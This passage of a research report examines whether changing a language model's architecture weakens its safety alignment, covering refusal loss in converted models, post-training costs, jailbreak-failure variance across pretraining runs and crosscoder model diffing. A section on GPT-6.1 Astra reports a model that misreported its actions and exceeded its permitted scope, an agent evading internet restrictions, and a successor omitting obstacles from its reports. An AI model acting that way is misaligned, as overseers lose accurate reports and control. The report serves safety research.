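On the other side, the imitation loss is an average over ordinary text, where refusals almost never occur. Imagine that one token in 100,000 is the first word of a reply to a harmful request. At that token the original refuses with a probability of 98 percent, while the converted model refuses with a probability of only 50 percent. Treating refusing and complying as the only two options, the divergence there is

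$$0.98\ln\frac{0.98}{0.50}+0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.50}\approx 0.60$$

Averaged over all the text, this adds about 0.000006 to the loss per token. The converted Pythia model of Moudgil and colleagues differs from its original by 0.011 in average loss, about 1,800 times as much. A converted model could therefore lose half of its refusals without any visible change in perplexity, and training would push only very weakly toward restoring them.

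The web pages, code and mathematics in OPAL's first three stages probably contain even fewer examples, since they aren't conversations between a user and an assistant. The new layers then have to carry information about a harmful request to the start of the response without having been trained on such requests. They may still do so if they have learned to imitate attention in general. But the fall in MMLU scores shows that learning to imitate attention on general text can leave gaps even in broad knowledge.

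Refusals are usually short, so errors have less time to accumulate than in long mathematical answers. This helps less with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before answering a request.

The layer-swapping method of Xia and colleagues would treat a layer that matters only for refusals as safe to replace, because it keeps a replacement if the score on the target task stays high. The obvious precaution is to include in the validation set both harmful requests and harmless ones that look suspicious.

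OPAL's last stage could be adapted in a similar way, by adding harmful requests to the prompts. Nobody would need to write refusals for them, because the original model supplies the target probabilities. In the example above, the divergence in the direction that OPAL uses is

$$0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.02}+0.50\ln\frac{0.50}{0.98}\approx 1.27$$

or about twice as large, since this direction penalises the new model more for complying where the original would almost never comply. Most of the correction would have to come from the opening tokens, though. If the converted model has already begun to comply, the original, whose refusals also depend mainly on the opening, may predict that it will go on complying. Limiting the answers to these prompts to a few dozen tokens would keep the opening from being swamped by the rest.

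### What models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 add

If a conversion ends with SFT on another model's answers, that data can also make the model less safe. DeepSeek fine-tuned several Qwen and Llama models on reasoning written by R1, its large mixture-of-experts model. Li and colleagues found that this kind of distillation generally made models less safe. For example, the 70-billion-weight Llama model's share of unsafe responses rose by about 51 percentage points in the test that encouraged compliance.

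A change of architecture can't explain the Llama model's decline in safety, because the model had the same layers before and after fine-tuning. The decline can look like a result of moving between architectures because R1 is an MoE model and these students are dense, but each student kept its own architecture throughout. Li and colleagues point to the mix of training data, in which reasoning, instruction following and safety are competing objectives trained into the same weights.

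The effect also varied between models. In a similar test on SorryBench, the R1-distilled version of Qwen3-8B gave unsafe responses to 9.0 percent of requests, compared with 16.1 percent for the ordinary Qwen3-8B. Some students started from base models, which had no alignment training to lose, so comparing these students with the chat versions of the same models shows the difference between two post-training recipes.

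The same confusion could arise with Zebra-Llama, which changes the layers and then adds SFT and DPO. If it refused fewer requests than the original Llama model, either the recurrent layers or the new data could be the cause. Giving the original model the same SFT and DPO would help separate the two. If its refusals fell by just as much, the data would be the more likely cause, and if they didn't fall, the conversion would be.

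## What re-tuning costs

Repeating alignment training on a new architecture takes compute, data, engineering time and another round of evaluation. Developers publish figures mainly for compute, and these cover all of post-training, not just alignment training. Re-running a finished recipe takes little compute compared with pretraining, but if the new model needs different settings, finding them can take many times the compute of the final run.

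### How much compute post-training takes

*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) breaks down the GPU-hours used for Olmo 3 (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). The table compares its figures for the final runs with those in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Olmo 3's Think models reason at length before answering, and its Instruct models answer directly.

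| Model | Post-training (GPU-hours) | All final training (GPU-hours) | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 2,788,000 | 0.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B Instruct | 7,128 | 1,128,040 | 0.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 4,169 | 250,682 | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 10,046 | 256,559 | 3.9% |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | 96,561 | 1,217,473 | 7.9% |

The Olmo shares are slightly too low because Morrison and colleagues count the first SFT stage, which both variants go through, as part of the base model. Tuning the Think models takes more energy because they generate so much text during RL. Their answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and for the 32B model, generating them took 87 percent of the energy used in DPO and RL.

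Long RL has also raised DeepSeek's spending on post-training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget of more than 10 percent of the pretraining cost. For a pretraining run the size of V3's, that would be at least 266,000 GPU-hours, over fifty times as many as V3's post-training used.

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's post-training of GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a public MoE model with 106 billion weights. Amazon did not pretrain the model, so there is no figure for post-training's share of total training. SFT made three passes over 9 million examples on 512 H200 GPUs, with eight GPUs per server. The RL stages used between 8 and 32 servers.

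Changing the architecture can take more compute than post-training. DeepSeek's switch to sparse attention took about 946 billion tokens of continued training. At V3's pretraining speed of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, that comes to about 170,000 GPU-hours. The true figure is probably higher because the switch used much longer texts.

### The search for new settings

Final runs are only a small part of what developers spend. Ai2 used 8.34 million GPU-hours to develop and train Olmo 3, and 82 percent went to experiments, failed runs and comparisons of settings. In every post-training stage the development share was above 91 percent. If development takes a share $d$ of a stage's compute, the whole stage costs

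$$\frac{1}{1-d}$$

times as much as its final run. For DPO, $d$ was 0.971, so the stage cost about 34 times its final run. For RL, with $d$ between 0.91 and 0.93, it cost 11 to 14 times as much. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a similar range, estimating that developing a recipe can easily take 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs.

A developer who moves a finished recipe to a new architecture would not have to repeat all of this, since many of the experiments went into choosing methods and data, but would have to repeat some of the search. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times to find the best learning rate and other settings for their particular base model. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days they spent on Olmo 3 Think 32B, using a cluster of 1,024 GPUs. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, the whole cluster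 would cost about $440,000 for those nine days and $2.75 million for all 56.

They would have needed such a search for any new base model, even one with the same architecture. Only any search beyond that is due to changing the architecture, and there seems to be no published figure for it.

### Reinforcement learning on Olmo Hybrid

For RL, the architecture affects the cost directly, because it determines how quickly the model writes and how much memory each answer needs. Merrill and colleagues projected the cost of generating answers for 1,684 RL steps, with 1,024 answers per step. These are the projections for answers of 32,000 tokens:

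| Model and setting | Tokens per second per node | GPUs | Time (hours) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 1,247 | 96 | 768.6 | 73,800 |
| Olmo Hybrid, faster setting | 1,422 | 64 | 689.9 | 44,200 |
| Olmo Hybrid, numerically stable setting | 1,066 | 64 | 920.4 | 58,900 |

The stable setting turns off compilation to limit rounding errors. The hybrid then writes more slowly than Olmo 3, but it still needs fewer GPU-hours:

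$$\frac{58.9}{73.8}=\frac{64}{96}\times\frac{920.4}{768.6}\approx 0.67\times 1.20\approx 0.80$$

The hybrid takes 20 percent longer to generate answers but uses a third fewer GPUs, which reduces total GPU time by 20 percent. It can use fewer GPUs because its recurrent layers take up little memory, so more answers fit on each GPU. In the faster setting, the reduction is 40 percent.

In March 2026, Interconnects reported the opposite, that the hybrid took more compute to train with RL than the dense model. The difference probably comes from the software. The main text of Merrill and colleagues' paper gives a speed of 654 tokens per second in the stable setting, while the table gives 1,066. According to a footnote, later improvements to vLLM recovered much of the gap with Olmo 3, so the slower figure looks like an older measurement. At 654 tokens per second, the same projection gives about 96,000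 GPU-hours, 30 percent more than for Olmo 3.

Even the newer projection may favour the hybrid too much. Merrill and colleagues measured speed with 64 answers running at once on a node of eight GPUs, and their projected times match what we would expect if each answer were written just as fast in the full run. But the full run would put about 85 answers on each Olmo 3 node and 128 on each hybrid node. If a node could produce no more tokens per second than it did in the test, the stable hybrid would cost 17 percent more than Olmo 3. The real cost probably lies between that figure and the projection, which also leaves out the weight updates.

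Outside RL, a hybrid may be somewhat slower to train. *LinMix* (2026) reports that pretraining a hybrid with a billion weights took 272 GPU-hours, compared with 233 for a model of the OLMo 2 design on the same number of tokens. SFT does much the same computation for each token, so the slowdown there could be similar. But Olmo Hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early tests.

### What a copied update saves

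Adding the old model's weight update before fine-tuning can give the new model a better starting point. Lin and colleagues tested this on the five OLMo 2 checkpoints. They added an update from another checkpoint to each one, then ran the usual 30,000 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics. The table compares GSM8K scores with and without the added update. The ranges cover updates from the four other checkpoints.

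| OLMo 2 checkpoint | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned directly | Copied update, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phase, 300,000 steps | 13.2 | 45.1 | 48.1–50.1 |
| First phase, 600,000 steps | 19.4 | 50.7 | 55.6–57.6 |
| First phase, 929,000 steps | 24.4 | 60.4 | 62.7–63.7 |
| Second phase, 6,000 steps | 64.5 | 75.7 | 76.2–78.6 |
| Second phase, 12,000 steps | 65.5 | 75.5 | 77.2–78.8 |

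After the same number of steps, the copied update added 0.5 to 6.9 points. Lin and colleagues also report faster convergence. They show this with learning curves but don't give the number of steps saved.

The size of the gain depended little on how well the update matched the checkpoint. The earliest update initially cut the last checkpoint's score to 19.6, but fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6, compared with 77.2 after fine-tuning with the closest update. Part of the benefit may come from the earlier round of training on the same examples that the copied update contains. Reusing the update still saves compute for a developer who has already run that round. The experiment covers only mathematics and a single architecture.

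### New data

Reusing existing text costs almost nothing. Chang and colleagues built their SFT mixture entirely from 17 public datasets, without hiring annotators or generating new responses. Models with other architectures had written some of the responses in those datasets.

Generating new data can take a lot of computation. For Olmo 3, Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer to produce and filter synthetic training data. These hours can't be compared directly with training hours because Frontier's AMD chips are slower than the Nvidia chips used for training. Comparing carbon emissions instead, Morrison and colleagues estimate 675 tonnes for data generation and 647 tonnes for all the final training runs, including pretraining.

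An architecture change requires repeating only some of that work. Selecting RL prompts of suitable difficulty is one part that depends on the model. Ai2 discarded prompts that its model already solved too often, and in most stages Chang and colleagues also dropped those that their model never solved. Different prompts will be easy or impossible for a new base model, so the selection has to run again even if the collection of prompts stays the same. Neither account includes a price for human preference labels.

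### Engineering and evaluation

There seem to be no published figures for how many working hours it takes to adapt a recipe. Olmo Hybrid gives some idea of the effort, since at least 5 of its 22 authors list work on making software for training or running language models support the new architecture. According to Interconnects in March 2026, the open-source tools for this type of hybrid would probably need another three to six months. Chang and colleagues avoided much of this work by choosing a base model that their software already supported, which isn't possible for a developer who designs a new architecture.

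Papers also rarely report how much compute evaluation takes. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), which compares DPO settings across models of several sizes, is an exception. Evaluation took 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours it reports, or 29 percent. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights trained on one of the datasets, evaluation took more GPU-hours than training (410 against 234). Reasoning models take even more compute to evaluate because they write long answers to test questions.

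These figures cover capability tests and ratings by judge models. Safety evaluation may also need people to look for new attacks, and no one seems to have published the cost of repeating that evaluation after an architecture change. The developer may also need tests that the old model didn't require, such as running an MoE model with fewer experts or having a diffusion model generate text in a different order.

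### Generating data from a written specification

A developer can reduce the cost of new data by keeping the existing behaviour specification and having the new model write its own training examples. The model drafts a response, criticises the draft against the specification, and revises it, and the developer trains the model on the revised responses. These data are on-policy, so they avoid the mismatch that may arise when a new model is trained on an old model's responses.

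The compute needed is modest. A developer who wants 100,000 examples, with 500 tokens each for the draft, critique and revision, would need to generate 150 million tokens. In the stable setting, Olmo Hybrid generates 1,565 tokens per second per node at lengths of around 4,000 tokens, so one node would need about 27 hours, or 213 GPU-hours. Post-training the 7B Instruct model took about twenty times as many GPU-hours.

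A new base model doesn't follow instructions reliably enough to generate good training data from a specification, so it needs some conventional SFT first. If it then misapplies a rule, its training data will contain the same error, so someone has to check the data. There seems to be no published test of whether generating data this way lowers the total cost of moving alignment training to a new architecture.

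### Automated alignment research

Searching for methods and settings takes researchers' time as well as compute, and AI agents can do part of this work. In *A3*, an early example, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) present an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce problems such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with little human help. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested this approach on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and jailbreaks.

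For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, wrote training programs, tried them on a small model and shared the results. Each attempt could use one GPU for about half an hour. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and 74 percent of their methods used responses written by the model being trained. Each agent cost about $4 per hour, so a full run cost at most about $960 plus GPU time. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 per hour.

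For all ten problems, the agents' best method improved the model's score on a safety test the agents had not seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Human researchers proposed methods for seven of the problems, and on those the agents' best result beat the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap to a perfect score and the humans closed 20 percent. The comparison favored the agents because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best, while the humans could not revise theirs after seeing results.

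The most relevant result for a developer's costs comes from a larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early checkpoint of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Its best dataset had about 2,400 examples, compared with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3. The checkpoint trained on that dataset scored 65 percent on Petri, an automated audit designed to provoke misbehaviour over several conversational turns. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

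This doesn't mean 2,400 examples can replace a full alignment stage. The checkpoint had already gone through some SFT with alignment data, and the audit covered only the ten problems. Claude Sonnet 5 also used Petri scores to choose the dataset, which probably inflates the result. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements persist after long RL on other tasks, which often follows in a real training recipe.

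Some evidence suggests that the search works on more than one architecture. The agents trained Qwen3.5-2B, from a family of hybrid models, for three of the ten problems and models from other families for the rest. But each problem had only one small target model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a method found on a transformer would work on a hybrid, or whether the search takes longer on one architecture than the other.

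Nobody has yet shown that either specification-generated data or automated research removes the cost of an architecture change. Both still need working software for the new model and tests that can detect what went wrong. Agents may also increase the compute bill, since their cheap labour makes it easy to run more experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that where no reliable test exists, automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers wrongly confident that a model is aligned.

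## Telling the effect of architecture from the effect of alignment

Developers rarely change only one thing between two models. If the newer one refuses fewer harmful requests, the cause could be its architecture, its alignment training or a poor match between the two. To tell these apart, researchers need to test both the old and the new architecture before and after the same stage of alignment training, which takes at least four measurements.

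### Four scores and three effects

| | Before the stage | After the stage |
|---|---|---|
| Old architecture | $y_{00}$ | $y_{01}$ |
| New architecture | $y_{10}$ | $y_{11}$ |

The architecture effect $A$ is the difference between the two models before the stage. The alignment effect $L$ is what the stage does to the old architecture. The interaction $I$ is how much more, or less, the same stage does to the new one:

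$$A=y_{10}-y_{00},\qquad L=y_{01}-y_{00},\qquad I=(y_{11}-y_{10})-(y_{01}-y_{00})$$

The whole change $y_{11}-y_{00}$ is then $A+L+I$, and the gap between the two finished models is $A+I$.

The scores that Merrill and colleagues report for Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid fill all four cells if DPO is the stage:

| Test | Olmo 3, before and after DPO | Hybrid, before and after DPO | $A$ | $L$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
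| AIME 2024 | 6.7, 23.5 | 6.7, 10.1 | 0.0 | +16.8 | −13.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.2, 20.4 | 8.8, 10.2 | +1.6 | +13.2 | −11.8 |
| MATH | 65.1, 79.6 | 66.7, 72.9 | +1.6 | +14.5 | −8.3 |
| IFEval | 81.7, 82.0 | 81.5, 80.5 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −1.3 |
| AlpacaEval | 21.8, 43.3 | 25.6, 56.3 | +3.8 | +21.5 | +9.2 |

In mathematics, the hybrid was level with or slightly ahead of the other model before DPO, so its final deficit comes entirely from the interaction between architecture and DPO. On AlpacaEval, that interaction favors the hybrid. These are mostly capability tests, and nobody seems to have published refusal results for both models before and after DPO. Ai2 has released checkpoints of both models, so a tester could probably measure refusals without training anything.

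It is tempting to read the −8.3 points on MATH as the price of the new architecture. But what the architecture costs depends on the order in which one makes the two changes. From Olmo 3 before DPO (65.1) to the hybrid after DPO (72.9), the total change is +7.8 points, and there are two ways to divide it:

| Order of the changes | Due to architecture | Due to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture first, then DPO | +1.6 | +6.2 |
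| DPO first, then architecture | −6.7 | +14.5 |

Both rows are correct; each assigns the interaction to whichever change comes second. Averaging them gives about −2.6 for the architecture and +10.4 for DPO, but this is only a convention for dividing the interaction and doesn't identify its cause. The 8.3 points can be described either as the hybrid responding badly to DPO or as these preference pairs suiting Olmo 3 better. Only a DPO run with different data or settings could provide evidence for one description over the other.

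The subtraction removes a confound from $I$ if the confound adds the same number of points before and after DPO. It doesn't remove confounds that change how much a model gains from DPO, and the hybrid's different pretraining data or long-text method could be one of these.

The stage also has to be the same in both rows. In Merrill and colleagues' scores for code, the hybrid trailed Olmo 3 by 2.5 points after the first phase of pretraining (17.1 against 19.6) and led by 0.8 after the middle phase (32.9 against 32.1), so the formula gives an interaction of +3.3. But the hybrid's middle phase used different data and a larger batch, so that number combines the effect of the architecture with the effect of those changes.

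For refusals, the size of the interaction also depends on the choice of scale. In the earlier example, the same reward model raised the old model's refusal rate from 10 to 94 percent and the new model's from 0.1 to 13 percent. In percentage points the interaction is about −71, which looks like a serious failure of the new model. In log odds both models gained 5, so the interaction is zero. The Olmo results in mathematics don't have this problem, because the hybrid starts level or ahead and ends behind, and no change of scale can remove that interaction.

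AIME has only 30 problems, so its interaction is less certain than the one on MATH. If each of the four scores for 2024 came from its own random draw of 30 problems, the interaction would have a standard error of about 11.5 points, nearly as large as the 13.4-point interaction itself. The true uncertainty is smaller because both models answered the same problems and the 2025 interaction has the same sign, but it can't be calculated exactly from the averages alone. Neither test shows what the results would be if Olmo 3 and the hybrid were pretrained again from new random starts.

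### How much two models of identical design differ

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026; a different group from the Amazon team behind Rufus-Air) measured how much refusals differ between such repeat runs. They started with 75 base models of the same architecture, each with a billion weights, that other researchers had pretrained on 100 billion tokens each. The models cover 25 data recipes (differently selected collections of text), with three pretraining runs per recipe. The runs on one recipe differ only in their seed, the number that fixes the random starting weights and the order of the data.

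Chang and colleagues put every base model through the same SFT and DPO twice, shuffling the training examples differently each time, which gave 150 models. They sampled 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts and recorded how often it failed to refuse. They then correlated these failure rates, prompt by prompt, for pairs of models. With only 20 samples per prompt, even two identical models would not correlate perfectly, so they corrected the raw correlation $r$ for sampling noise:

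$$r_{corrected}=\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

Each model's reliability $\rho$ measures how well the two halves of its samples agree. The last column of the table shows the share of prompts that the second model fails to refuse at least nine times in ten, among those that the first model fails to refuse at least that often.

| What the two models share | Correlation | Shared near-certain failures |
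|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run, post-trained twice | 0.984 | 75.0% |
| The data recipe, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 60.9% |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 58.7% |

A new pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The order was the same in all 25 data recipes. Chang and colleagues used the models' patterns of failures to correctly match all 75 pairs that shared a pretraining run. With only 50 randomly chosen prompts, the matches were still correct 98 percent of the time.

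Even repeating a run with its original seed does not reproduce the pattern. Chang and colleagues repeated one base model's run twice, and after post-training, the models from the three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, only slightly higher than that of models from different seeds. Graphics processors don't always perform calculations in the same order, and the resulting tiny differences apparently grow during a long run. Sharing only the starting weights, or only the data order, made no detectable difference.

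The data recipe accounts for the largest share of the variance in average failure rates, at 49 percent, followed by the pretraining run at 32 percent and the post-training seed at 19 percent. These shares are very uncertain, with 95 percent intervals of 12 to 70, 16 to 59 and 11 to 37 percent. A single model's failure rate estimates the average for its data recipe with a standard error of 3.44 points. That is about as large as the differences between recipes, so comparing one model from each of two recipes put the recipes in the wrong order 23.4 percent of the time.

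Training a new architecture from scratch requires a new pretraining run, so the new model's pattern of refusals would differ from the old model's even if the architecture had no effect. To show that the architecture has an effect, a tester would have to find that models with different architectures agree clearly less on what to refuse than models from separate runs of the same architecture do. No such comparison seems to have been published.

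This also affects which earlier safety test results a developer can reuse. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on the old model also worked best on the new one in 67 percent of model pairs after a new round of post-training, but in only 27 percent after a new pretraining run. A list of the old model's worst weaknesses is therefore a poor guide to those of a newly pretrained model, whether or not the architecture changed.

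Because a conversion continues the old model's pretraining run, it avoids most of this, but not all. Chang and colleagues cite a finding that branches of one pretraining run can refuse differently after identical post-training, even when only the last 1 percent of their tokens differ. A careful test of a converted model such as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp would therefore need a control that keeps the old architecture and is trained further on the same text.

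These figures come from small models with relatively little pretraining. On the same data, the loss of correlation from a new run was 0.204 at 150 million weights, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at a billion. That is too little evidence to predict what happens at the size of a commercial model. The automatic judge also missed many refusals, and a human audit of its labels lowered the average failure rate from 52.8 to 27.8 percent. But the main result does not seem to depend on the judge or the safety data. With human labels for four of the models, pairs that shared a run still had more similar failures than other pairs. On one data recipe, the gap was almost the same when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT.

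### Why successive releases cannot separate the causes

Most published comparisons involve neither repeat runs nor four cells. They compare a company's new model with its previous one. If the columns of the two-by-two table stand for the old and the new alignment recipe, two releases fill only opposite corners, the old architecture with the old recipe and the new architecture with the new recipe. The difference between them is $A+L+I$, one number for three unknowns. Suppose the new release refuses 8 percentage points more harmful requests than the old one. All of these explanations fit equally well:

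| Architecture effect | Alignment effect | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| −10 | +18 | 0 | +8 |
| 0 | +20 | −12 | +8 |

In the second row, the new architecture has made the model less safe, but better alignment training has hidden the decline. A third release doesn't help, because it adds one more number and three unknowns.

In practice more than three things change, usually including size, pretraining data and the pretraining run. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, found no steady improvement in safety over four generations of Google's Gemma models, and could not rule out the new architecture, the data mixture, the alignment recipe or greater capability as the reason.

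The size of a change in safety scores is at best a rough guide to whether architecture or alignment caused it. In comparisons by Li and colleagues, new post-training on an unchanged architecture moved safety scores by 15 to 51 points. Post-training alone could therefore explain a change of ordinary size between two releases, though the architecture may also have contributed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

With closed models, outsiders often don't know which parts changed. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The announcement credits the improvement to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't separate their effects. The direction of the change also depends on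 the test. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in internal safety and alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

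Jain's comments hint at the cause of the regression. The model had become better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up early, and Jain told the Journal that it was hard to let an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. Training that rewards a model for completing tasks may also reward it for ignoring limits that stand in the way. If that happened here, the regression would be an effect of post-training. But this is an inference, and Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. An incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access, doesn't help explain the regression, because that agent ran on a different model.

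OpenAI does not seem to have published a cause since then. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats Jain's description of what the earlier model did wrong but does not explain why it happened. According to system card highlights quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI also adjusted its refusals of high-risk requests after it noticed weaker resistance to jailbreaks.

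These highlights compare GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not with the shelved version. It is unclear from press accounts whether GPT-6.1 Astra's architecture differed from GPT-6 Astra's. A successful repair wouldn't identify the cause either, since further training can suppress a behaviour regardless of what produced it. The case is direct evidence that alignment can get worse from one version to the next, but it doesn't show whether architecture affects alignment.

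### Comparing the insides of two models

Behavioural tests find only the differences that someone thought of testing. Interpretability research, which studies what a network computes internally, can look for others. Its main tool for comparing two different networks is the crosscoder, which describes both models' activations with one shared dictionary of features. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. If $x^A$ and $x^B$ are the activations of models A and B on the same text, the crosscoder finds feature strengths $f_i$, nearly all of them zero, that reconstruct both:

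$$x^A\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad x^B\approx\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B$$

The vector $d_i^A$ is the direction that feature $i$ has in model A, and $d_i^B$ is its direction in model B. The two vectors can have different numbers of entries, so the models don't need the same width. A feature that exists only in model A should have a $d_i^B$ close to zero. Researchers measure this by the ratio

$$R_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}$$

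which is 0.5 for an evenly shared feature and 1 for one that belongs to model A alone.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models with different architectures. An ordinary crosscoder was poor at finding features exclusive to one model, because its training favours features that help reconstruct both. When they compared a Llama model with a Qwen model, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average ratio of only 0.89. They therefore reserved part of the dictionary, 5 percent in the main runs, for features that could belong to only one model.

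One comparison was between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and another was between GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen3-8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The first two models are both dense transformers and differ more in their training than in their design. The second pair differs more in architecture, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model and the distilled Qwen3-8B is dense. Neither pair includes a hybrid or diffusion model.

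To check what a feature does, Jiralerspong and Bricken added its direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model was writing. In GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting it made the model try to reproduce the text, although it mostly invented it. Adding it made the model refuse even to give a sandwich recipe, on copyright grounds. The strongest argument for the method is that they had not known about this difference beforehand. Other features controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in the two Qwen-based models, and claims of American superiority in Llama.

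Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to translate a direction that makes Llama sycophantic into one for Qwen. They found the shared features closest to the Llama direction and combined those features' Qwen directions into a new vector. Adding that vector to Qwen's activations made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. This comes closer to moving a safety-related direction between separately pretrained models than the lookup experiment by Zeng and colleagues. Chang and colleagues also cite work that carries refusal into other architectures by rotating the refusal direction. The Llama and Qwen models had both already gone through post-training, so the sycophancy result doesn't show that a translated direction would work in a new base model.

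Jiralerspong and Bricken note that most features the method marks as exclusive to one model correspond to no meaningful difference in behaviour, and they recommend it as a first screening before other tests. The results also vary with the crosscoder's random initialization. With the main settings, the broad feature for Communist Party positions appeared in all three runs, while the one for American superiority appeared in two. An exclusive feature is a direction with no direct counterpart in the other model, but that model may well represent the same concept differently.

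The main limitation in separating architecture from alignment is that a crosscoder doesn't show where a feature came from. The copyright feature probably comes from OpenAI's alignment training and not from the experts in GPT-OSS-20B, but that inference relies on general knowledge about how companies train models. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the origin of any feature. Their comparisons don't include a crosscoder trained on two pretraining runs of the same architecture, which would show how many exclusive features arise by chance. Comparing a model before and after alignment training could show when a feature appears, but their preliminary attempts to compare base models with fine-tuned ones ran into difficulties.

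### A test that could separate the causes

A test would need several pretraining runs of each architecture, on the same data and with models of about the same size. Merrill and colleagues made fully controlled comparisons of hybrids and transformers at small scales, but these concern pretraining efficiency and not what alignment training does afterwards. The number of runs matters more than the number of times one repeats the post-training. If the variance between pretraining runs is $\sigma_{run}^2$, the variance between repeats of the post-training is $\sigma_{post}^2$, and there are $n$ runs with $m$ repeats each, the average failure rate for one architecture has a standard error of

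$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{run}^2+\sigma_{post}^2/m}{n}}$$

In the study by Chang and colleagues, three pretraining runs with one post-training each reduce the error from 3.44 to 1.99 points. Their variance shares imply that post-training a single run three times would reduce it only to about 3.0. If a new architecture varies as much between runs as their models do, these are the differences that a comparison could distinguish from chance:

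| Pretraining runs per architecture | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest clear difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

The last column is 1.96 standard errors, which is slightly too small if the testers estimate the spread from only a few of their own runs.

Every base model would then be trained with two recipes, the old one unchanged and one that the developers have adjusted for the new architecture. The old architecture needs the adjusted recipe too, because otherwise an improvement that would have helped any model could look like a successful adaptation to the new design. The developers should also put equal effort into searching for settings on each architecture, so that neither gets the head start that Olmo 3 had. Applying both recipes to the same base models also reduces noise, because subtracting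 the two results partly cancels whatever is peculiar to a pretraining run.

| With the old recipe | With the adjusted recipe | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New architecture refuses less | It catches up, while the old one barely changes | The old recipe was a poor match for the new architecture |
| New architecture refuses less | Both improve equally and the gap stays | The architecture itself, or nobody has found a suitable recipe yet |
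| No clear gap | New architecture refuses more | The adjustment works mainly on the new architecture |
| Gap within the spread between runs | The same | No sign of an architecture effect |

Testers would measure safety on the base model and again after SFT, DPO and RL, since comparing only finished models can't show which stage produced a difference. Each test would use the same plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and harmless requests that look suspicious, with enough samples per prompt to estimate a rate. Testers should report changes in log odds as well as in percentage points, because base models rarely refuse. They would run a few capability tests to check that the software runs the new architecture properly, which matters for hybrids because they are sensitive to decoding settings. For a converted model, they would also switch off the new layers in turn to check that the model uses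 them.

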